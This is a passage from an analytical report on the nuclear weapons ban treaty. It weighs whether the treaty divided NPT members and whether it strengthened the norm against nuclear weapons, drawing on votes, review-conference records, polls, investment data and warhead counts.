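Critics attacked Lundin's methods. ICAN's *The Swedish TPNW inquiry* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark as saying that a scientific journal would have rejected the report for its substandard records. Lundin did not say which interviewee held which view, but wrote that he had tried not to base important conclusions on confidential sources. Readers can therefore check much of his reasoning about the treaty's text, but not how fairly he represented the people he interviewed.

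A more favourable report might not have changed the outcome. Mänsklig Säkerhet's *Anmärkningsvärt nej till kärnvapenförbud* (2019), a Swedish commentary, noted that polls showed broad public support for the ban, but that the centre-right parties' opposition left no majority in parliament for ratification. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Wallström also cited the lack of a majority when she announced in July 2019 that Sweden would not sign.

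### Switzerland

Switzerland is neutral and has no nuclear ally, yet its government, the Federal Council, decided in August 2018 not to sign the treaty it had voted for a year earlier. Officials from several departments had advised that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. They doubted that the treaty would produce disarmament without the nuclear-armed states and feared that it could weaken existing forums.

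They also gave a military reason. Switzerland was neutral and had no nuclear protection, but they wanted to keep that option open. If another country attacked Switzerland, the Swiss would probably fight alongside nuclear-armed states or their allies, and joining the ban would prevent them from sheltering under those states' nuclear umbrella.

The Swiss parliament disagreed. In June 2018 the lower house passed a motion by Carlo Sommaruga, a Social Democrat, instructing the government to sign the treaty as soon as possible and submit it for ratification. The upper house passed the motion in December. The Federal Council still did not sign. After another review, it decided in March 2024 that joining was not in the country's interest. It preferred to work for disarmament through the NPT, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made cooperation with NATO states more important.

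### Japan as a bridge

Japan warned at the opening of the 2017 talks that a treaty made without the nuclear-weapon states would deepen "the schism and division" among states, as Perkovich records. Japan had suffered two nuclear attacks and relied on American nuclear weapons, so it had reasons to understand both camps. In May 2017 its foreign minister, Fumio Kishida, who represented Hiroshima in parliament, announced a Group of Eminent Persons to propose ways to bring the two camps together.

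The group included experts from nuclear-armed states, umbrella states and states that supported the ban. In its 2018 recommendations, it accepted that deterrence might help stability in some circumstances, but called it a dangerous long-term basis for global security. The group also asked both camps to discuss hard questions, including what a state could do if its survival was at stake.

The experts could agree on this because they were not committing their governments to anything. Japan's official diplomacy was less successful. In 2017 its annual disarmament resolution did not mention the ban and softened earlier language on disarmament, and votes for it in the General Assembly's First Committee fell to 144, from 167 the year before. Japan also did not attend the treaty's first three meetings, even as an observer, which made it harder for Japan to act as a bridge to the ban's supporters.

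### What would have satisfied the critics?

Some of the critics' demands concerned the treaty's text, while others required the nuclear-armed states to act.

| Demand | Who made it | Was it possible without the nuclear-armed states? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol for every party | Sweden, Switzerland | Yes, but Brazil opposed it |
| NPT membership for every party | Mount and Nephew | Yes, but it would have excluded four nuclear-armed states until they disarmed |
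| Clearer definitions and a narrower ban on assistance | Sweden | Yes |
| A transition period for states that rely on deterrence | Lundin | On paper, but it would have weakened the ban |
| A tested plan for dismantling and inspection | Perkovich | Only in part |
| Enforcement and protection against attack | Perkovich | No |

The 2017 conference could have met most of the demands about the text, and the parties could still meet some. Lundin suggested that they agree, by majority vote if necessary, to treat the NPT, the test-ban treaty and the Additional Protocol as obligatory. They did not do so at their first three meetings.

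Even a better text would probably not have brought in Sweden or Switzerland. Both wanted to keep military options that any real ban on nuclear deterrence would remove. Lundin's proposed transition period might have solved this problem for Sweden, but it would have let umbrella states go on relying on nuclear weapons, and the ban's supporters wanted to end that reliance.

Perkovich thought the nuclear-armed states should design a model system for disarmament without promising to adopt it, much as they design weapons they may never build. None had publicly done so, which he took as evidence of bad faith. States without nuclear weapons could have started on parts of the design, such as rules for civilian nuclear fuel, but for warheads they needed a partner that had built them. Norway had worked with Britain a decade earlier to practise inspecting the dismantling of a mock weapon.

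## Did the treaty divide the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Critics warned in 2017 that the ban would weaken the NPT and divide its members. If they were right, at least some of these things should have happened since: states left the NPT or stopped taking it seriously, review conferences failed because of the ban, governments moved further apart in their votes and speeches, or nuclear inspections became weaker. The evidence for most of these effects is poor. It is better for the growing divide in votes and speeches, although the ban was only one of several causes.

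### Have states left or neglected the NPT?

No party had left the NPT by May 2026. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts 191 parties, the same number as in 2017.

It is harder to rule out that members are neglecting the NPT. More than 150 states took part in the 2022 review conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Member State Reactions at the Close of the 2022 NPT Review*. The association puts the number for 2026 at 130. *The NPT after New York*, an analysis by the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, says that delegations in 2026 were smaller and more junior than usual, and that only four countries sent a minister to deliver their opening statement. It suggests that countries with few diplomats may increasingly want to prioritize other forums.

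The ban may have led some governments to send smaller or more junior delegations to the NPT conference. Its own review conference took place in New York six months later, and a small foreign ministry that wanted to attend both had to pay for both. But few governments expected much from the NPT conference, and that alone would be enough to explain the change. Blaming the ban would require evidence that its members cut their delegations more than similar countries outside it did.

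The United States dismissed the conference most bluntly, with its delegate saying that the parties might have witnessed "the end of the relevancy of the Review Conference process". The New Agenda Coalition, four of whose six members are parties to the ban, complained instead that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility. Its members would have had less reason to complain if they had given up on the NPT.

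### Why the review conferences failed

Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had often failed before negotiations on a ban began. Those of 1980, 1990, 2005 and 2015 ended without an agreed final document, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty but could not agree on a review of how it was working. The five most recent conferences went as follows.

| Conference | Agreed document? | Main dispute that blocked agreement | The ban at the time |
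|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | No | The agenda, earlier disarmament promises, Iran and the Middle East | No organised campaign |
| 2010 | Yes | None | Humanitarian Initiative just beginning |
| 2015 | No | A conference on a Middle East zone | No mandate to negotiate |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant | In force |
| 2026 | No | Iran's nuclear programme and the attacks on it | In force |

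Delegates to the 2005 review conference spent much of its four weeks arguing about the agenda. The Bush administration did not want to reaffirm the disarmament promises of 2000, Egypt wanted more pressure on Israel, and Iran resisted criticism of its nuclear programme.

The 2010 conference succeeded partly because the parties promised to hold a meeting in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Arab states had sought such a zone for decades, mainly because of Israel's nuclear weapons. The meeting never took place, and at the 2015 conference the United States blocked the final document over a proposal for a new meeting. The General Assembly voted to start negotiations on a ban 19 months later, so the ban treaty cannot have caused the 2015 failure, which was the first of three in a row.

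At the 2022 review conference, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Some commentators had expected the ban treaty to be a breaking point at the conference, but the European Leadership Network questioned that prediction as the conference began. ICAN, which campaigns for the ban, counted more than 120 countries speaking in the general debate and only three, Belarus, Greece and Switzerland, that criticised or questioned the treaty. The governments that did not criticise it had not necessarily changed their minds, and many of them condemned Russia instead.

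The 2026 conference opened about two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. On the first day the United States objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. The final draft stated that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran refused to accept the criticism and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its internationally safeguarded nuclear facilities.

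The ban's supporters mostly seem to have been willing to accept weak texts. This weakens a possible objection from the ban's critics, that the causes above were only the immediate ones and that years of argument about the ban had made everyone less willing to compromise. In 2022, many states thought the draft lacked ambition but did not want to block it. In 2026, the New Agenda Coalition said that many non-nuclear-weapon states had shown considerable flexibility, and no account of the last day blames those states for the failure.

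At both conferences, a dispute about a war blocked agreement, and the states on either side of it would have disagreed even without the ban. Two conferences are too few, though, to show that the ban had no effect on the chance of agreement.

### How the 2026 draft changed

The conference president, Do Hung Viet, began with a 13-page draft and revised it four times. The last version was eight pages long and still mentioned the ban treaty. It also kept the reference to Article VI, the principle that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and a call for nuclear-weapon states to ratify the 1996 test-ban treaty, which the United States had tried to remove.

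Most of the cuts relieved the nuclear-weapon states of specific commitments or criticism. The United Nations account lists the following among the points that delegates removed or weakened:

- the urgency of disarmament
- the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not mean that five states may keep nuclear weapons indefinitely
- criticism of states that were modernising and expanding their arsenals
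- promises not to use nuclear weapons first
- a successor to the last American-Russian treaty on strategic arms
- a halt to producing fissile material
- legally binding guarantees for states without nuclear weapons
- human control over nuclear weapons

According to the Arms Control Association, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove the more specific disarmament measures. They were quarrelling in public at the same time. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, and China accused an unnamed country, clearly the United States, of exaggerating threats to justify its own spending.

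The United States later said it had been prepared to accept the final version, which included the reference to the ban. Russia regretted that Viet had not put the draft forward for adoption. Both governments had promised in 2018 never to join the ban treaty, but neither seems to have thought a mention of it was reason to block the document. The mention was easy to accept because it created no duty, whereas the disarmament language they removed would have committed them to more.

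Delegates also deleted language on nuclear sharing, in which an ally hosts American bombs, and on the nuclear umbrella. The ban prohibits both for its members, so its supporters and the umbrella states disagreed most directly on this part of the text. But Russia and China also oppose American nuclear sharing, and many non-aligned states questioned it long before 2017, so Western European governments would have had to defend it in 2026 even without the ban.

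The nuclear scholar Hassan Elbahtimy writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that agreement seemed within reach until the very end, with only a few issues unresolved. That is easier to explain if states without nuclear weapons were willing to settle for very little than if the NPT's members had split into two camps that could no longer agree on a text.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has adopted a resolution supporting the ban every year since 2018. The table compares three of these votes with the 2016 vote that started the negotiations. The 2018 and 2021 figures are from the UN General Assembly's official records, both titled *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2018, 2021). The 2025 figures are from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

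| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Share voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (mandate) | 113 | 35 | 13 | 22% |
| 2018 | 126 | 41 | 16 | 22% |
| 2021 | 128 | 42 | 16 | 23% |
| 2025 | 119 | 45 | 12 | 26% |

The members were already divided in 2016, before the treaty had a text, and the division barely changed over the next five years. By 2025 there was slightly more opposition and there were fewer abstentions, which would fit a shrinking middle ground, but the change was only a few votes. Part of the increase in opposition is probably explained by Finland and Sweden, which joined NATO in 2023 and 2024 because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Votes for the treaty fell between 2021 and 2025, but support fell less than the count suggests because ten fewer states voted.

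The division closely follows military alliances, most of which are decades older than the ban. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) classifies 33 of Europe's 47 states as opposed to the treaty and all 54 African states as supportive. It counts 33 umbrella states worldwide, 29 of them in Europe.

Other votes in 2025 suggest that the size of the split depends heavily on the question.

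| Subject of the resolution, 2025 | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1996 test-ban treaty | 176 | 1 | 3 |
| A treaty to end production of fissile material | 166 | 2 | 9 |
| Japan's disarmament resolution | 147 | 5 | 26 |
| Humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons | 135 | 11 | 33 |
| The ban treaty | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| A convention against using nuclear weapons | 116 | 50 | 11 |

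India rejects the ban treaty and has proposed the convention against using nuclear weapons since 1982, yet its resolution attracted more opposition than the ban did. The umbrella states evidently vote against any text that would outlaw the use of the weapons they rely on, even one unrelated to the 2017 treaty. Nearly all states could still support the test-ban treaty and negotiations on fissile material.

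Japan's resolution is better evidence for the critics. In December 2017, five months after states adopted the ban, 156 states voted for the resolution, 11 fewer than the year before, and abstentions rose by eight to 24. Supporters of the ban objected both to the resolution's silence on the new treaty and to its weaker language on disarmament, according to The Japan Times' *U.N. adopts Japan's nuke abolition motion* (2017), so the ban was part of the reason for the drop. But Japan could have prevented at least some of the loss of support by keeping the earlier language.

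Governments have continued to argue over the resolution's details. In 2022, when the United States co-sponsored it, the General Assembly's First Committee held 18 separate votes before approving it, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Takes 18 Separate Votes to Approve Japan-United States Draft Resolution*.

Support for Japan's resolution has not returned to its earlier level. It received 147 votes in 2025 and, according to Japan's foreign ministry, 148 on 3 December 2026, with 6 against and 23 abstentions. The ban cannot explain all of the lasting decline, because the resolution covers many subjects, including several on which Russia and China disagree with the West.

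The ban has also caused disputes over resolutions on other subjects. In 2021 Brazil complained that some states were requesting separate votes on a text only because it welcomed the ban's entry into force. The United Nations' *Delegates Approve 25 Draft Resolutions, Decisions on Disarmament, Non-Proliferation Issues* says delegates expressed this view throughout the day. *UN General Assembly 1st Committee Voting Records on NPT-related agenda*, by the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, found that the five nuclear-weapon states tended to oppose resolutions from certain coalitions, mostly because the resolutions mentioned the ban.

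These disputes made agreement harder, because states that might have agreed on a text about another subject now had to vote on whether to mention the ban. But the ban accounts for only some of the First Committee's disputes. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will, delegations also requested votes on individual paragraphs of texts about weapons in space, military uses of artificial intelligence and conventional arms.

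### Measuring the distance between speeches

Votes record only yes, no or abstain, so researchers have also tried to measure how far apart governments are in what they say. Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, compared national statements at NPT review conferences using Wordfish, a statistical method that political scientists often use to place party manifestos on a left-right scale.

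Wordfish assumes that governments with different positions use some words at different rates. If λ is the expected number of times that statement *i* contains word *j*, the standard model is:

log λ*ᵢⱼ* = α*ᵢ* + ψ*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ*

Here α allows for the length of the statement and ψ for how common the word is overall. β measures how strongly the word distinguishes one end of the line from the other, and θ is the position of the government that gave the statement. A computer estimates all four from the word counts alone, without a list of which words favour which side. Researchers then have to interpret what the line represents.

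Barnum and Lo interpreted their scale as running from an emphasis on non-proliferation to an emphasis on disarmament. They found little evidence that the nuclear-weapon states and the other parties had been moving apart on this scale, which casts doubt on the idea that growing disagreement was about to unravel the NPT.

They published this before the first review conference after the ban, which the pandemic delayed from 2020 to 2022. Their result therefore cannot show whether the ban divided the parties, but it does offer evidence about the years before the ban. If positions had not moved much further apart by then, a sudden divergence in goals probably did not produce the treaty. States without nuclear weapons may have wanted roughly what they had always wanted, but lost patience.

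The method can also miss a good deal of disagreement, because two governments can use the same words about Article VI and mean different things, and a diplomat who is about to walk out may still give a polite speech. *Multidimensional conflicts over disarmament and international security*, a study of First Committee speeches, objects that work such as Barnum and Lo's covers a narrow subject at particular moments.

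Text analysis also suggests that the ban's supporters do not all agree. The European Leadership Network used a computer model to analyze every statement at the treaty's first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, and concluded that calling it a meeting of friends would be misleading. Some disagreement was likely because observers from umbrella states attended. Still, the analysis is a reason not to assume that the 119 states that voted for the ban in 2025 all want the same thing from the NPT.

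### Have inspections become weaker?

The clearest sign that the ban had weakened safeguards would be a government citing it as a reason to drop or refuse the IAEA's Additional Protocol. No party is known to have dropped the protocol for this reason, and Brazil was already refusing it before the ban.

The worst safeguards dispute in 2026 involved Iran, which voted for the ban in 2017 but never joined it. The IAEA's board had found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, and two nuclear-armed states had bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. The ban could still do harm if a government used it as an excuse to resist inspectors, but so far there is little evidence of this danger.

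### Which caused which?

The order of events suggests that disagreement within the NPT helped to produce the ban. The failure of the 2005 review conference prompted the proposal for ICAN, and the failure of the 2015 conference prompted a surge of support for the Humanitarian Pledge. American allies also split from most other states in the UN working group's vote of August 2016, before negotiations began. The treaty itself therefore could not have caused that split, although the prospect of one may have made governments choose sides sooner.

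Egeland, Hugo, Løvold and Nystuen argued in *The nuclear weapons ban treaty and the non-proliferation regime* (2018) that the ban was compatible with the NPT and that critics were wrong to expect it to undermine the older treaty. Müller and Wunderlich, in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States* (2020), traced the ban to frustration with the lack of progress on disarmament under the NPT. Both articles appeared before the 2022 conference, so they are better guides to why states wanted a ban than to its later effects. Legal compatibility also does not fully answer the critics, since the supporters of two compatible treaties can still refuse to work together.

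A third possibility is that something else caused both the ban and the later divisions. Stalled disarmament could have persuaded many states to support a ban and also made them resent the nuclear-weapon states at NPT meetings. Worsening relations between the major powers could then have made agreement harder for everyone. China's delegate made a similar point at the end of the 2026 conference, saying that arms control does not operate in a vacuum.

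The Ban Monitor attributes the growing reliance on nuclear weapons mainly to changes in relations between the major powers. It mentions strains in American alliances, Russia's war against Ukraine and uncertainty about China's foreign policy. This explanation fits the failures of 2022 and 2026 better than any that treats the ban as the main cause. It also clears the treaty of blame, which is convenient for a publication that supports the ban.

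This explanation fits 2015 less well, because the dispute over a Middle East zone was much older than the war in Ukraine and relations between the major powers do not fully explain it. Regional conflicts have repeatedly blocked agreement at NPT conferences, with or without a ban treaty and whether relations between the major powers were good or bad.

Stalled disarmament and international conflict probably caused most of the division among NPT members. The ban grew partly out of frustration over the lack of progress on disarmament, and then added some friction, mainly in the General Assembly. The critics were right that it would make some compromises harder, but they have not shown that any NPT conference failed because of it.

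Better data could change this judgement. Researchers could extend Barnum and Lo's measurements to the 2022 and 2026 conferences to see whether positions moved apart suddenly after 2017. A sudden shift would not be enough to blame the ban, because Russia invaded Ukraine in the same period. Researchers would also need to compare states that joined the ban, such as Indonesia in 2024 and Ghana in 2025, with similar states that did not, before and after each one joined. If the states that joined then changed their votes, sent smaller delegations to NPT meetings or became less willing to compromise, while the similar states did not, the ban would be a more likely cause than a war that affected all of them.

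Records of who asked for which changes to the drafts could also show whether governments gave up other disarmament language in return for a mention of the ban, or whether the nuclear-weapon states would have removed that language anyway.

The next NPT review conference is due in 2031. If relations between the major powers have improved by then and the parties reach agreement with the ban still in force, it will be hard to argue that the ban was the main obstacle, but critics will have a much stronger case if the conference fails over the ban despite better relations.

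## Did the treaty strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons?

If the ban is stigmatising nuclear weapons as its supporters hoped, what people say about the weapons should change first, then government policy, and finally the arsenals. So far there is some evidence that people talk about the weapons differently, very little that policy has changed in the states that matter most, and none that arsenals have shrunk.

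In the Arms Control Association's statement to the 2026 review conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff, a supporter of the treaty, credited it with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use, sharing and testing. But she also said it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" to disarm.

Any judgement has to allow for Russia's invasion of Ukraine 13 months after the treaty took effect, when many governments became more interested in nuclear protection. The treaty may have kept things from getting even worse, but that is very hard to test.

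### What voters think

The political scientists Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog tested whether governments could persuade their citizens not to support the ban. In this kind of survey experiment, researchers ask a control group whether their country should join the treaty. They ask other randomly chosen groups the same question after showing them an official objection, such as that joining would harm national security. The difference in support between each of these groups and the control group measures the objection's effect.

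Their Japanese study, published in 2020, surveyed 1,333 people. In the control group, about 75 per cent wanted Japan to join and about 18 per cent opposed it. Neither policy arguments nor social pressure turned a majority against the treaty. In a similar experiment they published in 2022 on the United States, baseline support was lower, at roughly two-thirds, and official objections reduced it.

The results are good news for campaigners, but they do not show that the treaty changed anyone's mind. Neither study measured opinion before 2017, and the Japanese public had opposed nuclear weapons for decades. Most respondents had probably thought little about the treaty before they were surveyed, and agreeing with it committed them to nothing.

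Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. In 2017 the scholars Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city could save 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 per cent approved of the strike, even when it would kill two million civilians. Many people evidently support abolishing nuclear weapons in general but would still approve of using them in a bad enough war.

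Newer polls are less encouraging for the ban. In 2022, 52 per cent of Germans polled for the television programme *Panorama* wanted American nuclear bombs to stay in the country. In 2025, 76 per cent of South Koreans polled by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Neither poll included a question about the ban, so the results do not directly contradict the earlier experiments. But campaigners had hoped to use public opinion against the nuclear umbrella, and in these two countries it seems to have shifted towards support for nuclear weapons.

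In Japan, even strong public support for the treaty has not changed government policy. The government refused to observe the 2026 review conference, and the foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said that attending "would send the wrong message", according to Jiji Press's *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026). The mayor of Hiroshima objected that the refusal went against the wishes of atomic bomb survivors. Few Japanese voters choose a government on this issue, so ministers risk little by disagreeing with the majority.

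### Banks and pension funds

Campaigners can cite successes with investors. In 2022, PAX and ICAN counted 101 financial institutions with policies against investing in nuclear weapons producers, and 59 of those policies were comprehensive. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in such companies.

The Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would stop investing in nuclear-weapon producers six months after the vote in New York, which makes some influence plausible. The Netherlands had rejected the treaty, so ABP had no legal duty under it to divest. But ABP decided to give up tobacco companies at the same time, so it was reviewing its ethical rules more widely. Norway's state pension fund had excluded producers of key nuclear-weapon components long before the treaty existed. Better evidence of the treaty's influence would be an institution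 citing it as a reason for an exclusion, or institutions in countries that joined adopting exclusions faster than similar ones elsewhere.

The campaigners' 2025 survey found that 260 institutions held about $514 billion in shares and bonds of 24 nuclear weapons companies, compared with about $314 billion in the 2013 survey. The surveys used different methods, and arms companies' share prices rose sharply after 2022, so the higher figure does not mean that investors deliberately put in $200 billion more. Still, divestment was too small to keep the total down.

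A 2025 decision by the European Commission suggests why the treaty's influence on investors is limited. The Commission clarified which weapons producers certain sustainable investment benchmarks had to exclude. It listed landmines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons, all of which most EU members had banned by treaty, but not nuclear weapons, which most EU members rely on. The list therefore gives fund managers no reason to avoid a company that makes nuclear missiles.

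### The observers

Observing the treaty's meetings is about the smallest policy change an umbrella state can make, so it is a sensitive test of the treaty's influence.

| Meeting | Umbrella states known to have observed |
|---|---|
| Vienna, June 2022 | Australia, Belgium, Germany, Netherlands, Norway |
| New York, November–December 2023 | Australia, Belgium, Germany, Norway |
| New York, March 2025 | Australia |
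| New York, November–December 2026 | Australia |

Finland and Sweden also observed in Vienna, a month after applying to join NATO.

Domestic politics brought several of these governments to the first meetings. The three parties that formed Germany's government in 2021 had promised in their coalition agreement to observe. In Vienna, Germany told the treaty's parties that it could not join because the treaty conflicted with its membership of a nuclear alliance. Still, the attendance of four NATO members was a small achievement for the ban's supporters, because the alliance had officially rejected the treaty.

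The NATO observers stopped attending as the war in Ukraine went on and European governments came to value American protection more but trust it less. An ally might reasonably fear that even observing would look like doubt about deterrence. Motegi gave much the same reason for Japan's absence. Domestic politics also mattered. Germany's coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the country held an election just over a week before the 2025 meeting. It is hard to say how much each reason contributed.

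Australia is the exception. The Labor Party promised in 2018 to sign and ratify the treaty once in government, and Anthony Albanese, now prime minister, pushed hardest for the promise. Kawasaki notes that since Labor took office in 2022, Australia has observed every meeting and abstained on the ban in the General Assembly instead of voting against it. For the review conference, it chose its most senior representative so far, Sharon Claydon, the deputy speaker of the lower house.

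This is probably the best evidence that the ban has changed the official conduct of an umbrella state. Labor could promise to sign only because the treaty existed, and the new position has lasted more than four years. But Australia has not signed. Evans (2026) reports in *Deputy Speaker must take Australia to nuclear weapon ban treaty review*, a statement for ICAN's Australian branch, that the party renewed its commitment in July, and quotes a campaigner who says that Claydon's constituency may become a base for nuclear-capable American submarines. The government's conduct has changed much more at the UN than in its alliance with the United States.

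The Lowy Institute counted 41 states that have nuclear weapons or rely on American ones for protection. None of them voted in favor of the ban in the General Assembly in December 2025. Australia came closest by abstaining.

### More reliance on nuclear weapons

Norwegian People's Aid finds that many other umbrella states have taken a larger part in nuclear strike exercises since 2022 and given more conventional support to nuclear operations. By its reading of the treaty, all 33 umbrella states assisted or encouraged prohibited activities in 2025, and more states contravened the clause on assistance than any other clause. It also identifies seven states that host another country's nuclear weapons: Belarus, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

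Britain has clearly reversed an earlier nuclear reduction. It removed nuclear weapons from its air force in the 1990s and kept only those on its submarines. In 2025 it announced that it would buy 12 American F-35A aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a yearbook summary by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

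Several European governments, including Germany's, also want nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement those with the United States. President Emmanuel Macron said in March 2026 that France was already in talks with Germany and Britain, and that other European countries were interested. These governments are mostly reacting to Russia and to doubts about the United States, but they do not seem to regard nuclear protection as shameful.

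Japan may loosen its restrictions on nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s, its governments have promised not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government is considering an emergency exception to the promise not to allow them in, according to *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026). Kawasaki connects the debate to a new nuclear cruise missile that the United States might deploy in East Asia.

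Norwegian People's Aid also reports more discussion in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea about acquiring nuclear weapons. All four have promised in the NPT not to acquire them, and discussing the option is far from choosing it. But a strong norm would make the option hard to raise, and people in these countries are now debating it openly.

The treaties that inspired the ban have lost members. Lithuania left the convention on cluster munitions in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in January and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty, and they wanted to be able to use the weapons against an invasion.

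These withdrawals matter for the nuclear ban because its supporters had relied on the comparison with earlier weapons bans. In *The Future of Arms Control Lies in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, published in *Arms Control Today*, ICAN's executive director, Parke (2024), pointed out that France, Britain and other NATO members had joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, and inferred that they accepted the principle of banning weapons that cause lasting harm. The five governments that withdrew had also accepted this principle until they thought they might need the weapons.

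More than 150 states remain in the landmine treaty, so the norm against landmines has not collapsed. No state has left the nuclear ban, but none of its parties relied on nuclear weapons when they joined. The ban has therefore not yet been tested in the way the landmine treaty was when these five countries withdrew.

### Condemning nuclear threats

Supporters' strongest claim for the treaty's influence concerns Russia. They begin with June 2022, when the treaty's parties condemned all nuclear threats. That November, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, declared in Bali that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible", and they repeated this in New Delhi in September 2023. The G20 includes Russia, the United States, China, India, France and Britain.

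Parke argues that the G20, Xi Jinping, the German chancellor Olaf Scholz and NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, all echoed the condemnation of nuclear threats by the ban's parties. She adds that nuclear experts judge that such condemnations persuaded Russia to stop making overt threats. She cites an article by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces. If she is right, stigma affected the behaviour of the state with the most nuclear weapons.

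The second step of her argument is more plausible than the first. Russia did make fewer overt threats for a time after late 2022. China and India were important to Russia during the war, and their disapproval could have harmed its interests. But American officials had also privately warned Moscow of serious consequences if it used a nuclear weapon. Both kinds of pressure came at about the same time, so it is difficult to tell which one worked.

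The evidence for the first step, from the ban's parties to the G20, is thin. The parties' condemnation had no obvious effect on Vladimir Putin, who made one of his most explicit threats three months later, on 21 September 2022, and said he was not bluffing. Scholz made the remarks Parke cites that same day, and Stoltenberg made his a week later. Putin's threat gave both men reason to object, with or without the Vienna declaration. Xi's objection in early November was consistent with China's long-standing promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

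The ban's parties could have influenced the G20. Indonesia, which chaired the Bali summit, had already signed the treaty, as had Brazil, and Mexico and South Africa were parties. Their diplomats had recently worked on similar language, and these governments may have pressed for the sentence. Drafting records or interviews with the negotiators could show whether they did. The similarity of the two texts isn't enough to establish it, especially as the G20 said "inadmissible" and did not condemn anyone.

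A leader's call for a ban may not reflect the treaty's influence, as a more recent example shows. On 19 November 2026, Xi, Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed the familiar principle that a nuclear war must never be fought, but they did not promise to reduce their arsenals. Xi said in his opening remarks that nuclear weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed". ICAN's Australian branch replied that the ban he wanted already existed. But Xi had used similar words in Geneva in January 2017, as Asagiri notes, and negotiations on the ban did not begin until that March.

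Norwegian People's Aid found aggressive rhetoric in 2025 but no conduct that amounted to a threat to use nuclear weapons under its reading of the treaty. That finding covers only one year, and a government that relies on deterrence can convey a threat without stating it. Russia, for example, says it has deployed nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in December 2025 it released a video of a missile there that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

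### Warheads and budgets

The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier. The estimates by Norwegian People's Aid, which works with the Federation of American Scientists, show why the fall is misleading.

| Warheads | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available for military use | 9,604 | 9,745 | +141 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 2,727 | 2,442 | −285 |
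| Total | 12,331 | 12,187 | −144 |

The total number of warheads fell only because Russia and the United States took apart warheads they had already retired. After a long decline, the number available for use reached a low of 9,272 in 2017, the year the ban was adopted, and has risen every year since.

That is almost certainly a coincidence, since governments plan arsenals many years ahead. The rise is also modest, about 5 per cent in nine years, and partly reflects new information about old weapons. *World nuclear forces*, the yearbook's chapter on nuclear arsenals (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), attributes its higher estimate for Russia partly to a reassessment. Kristensen and Korda also work on the federation's estimates, so the agreement between the two sets of figures is not independent confirmation.

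There is little doubt, though, that the trend is toward nuclear buildup. About 4,012 warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft in January 2026, roughly 100 more than a year earlier. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them were on high alert, most of them Russian or American. China had about 620 warheads, up from 600, and more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Macron ordered an increase in French warheads in March 2026. Britain had raised its stockpile cap from 225 to 260 in 2021, two months after the ban took effect.

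Governments have also become more secretive. Britain no longer publishes the size of its arsenal, and France announced in March that it would stop too. Their motive is more likely to be strategic ambiguity than embarrassment caused by stigma. Outsiders now know less about whether the arsenals are growing.

New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its declarations also gave researchers official figures to check their estimates against. Russia had already stopped American inspections in 2023. SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads in the coming years.

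ICAN puts spending on nuclear weapons in 2025 at $118.8 billion, 19 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest figure since it began counting in 2020. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026) reports that the United States spent $69.2 billion, about 58 per cent of the total. Al Bawaba's *$119 billion* (2026) gives figures of $13.5 billion for China, $12.6 billion for Britain, $9.5 billion for Russia and $7.7 billion for France. These figures are better for following a trend than for comparing countries. Russia, for instance, pays its engineers much less than Britain does, so it can maintain a far larger arsenal on a smaller budget in dollars.

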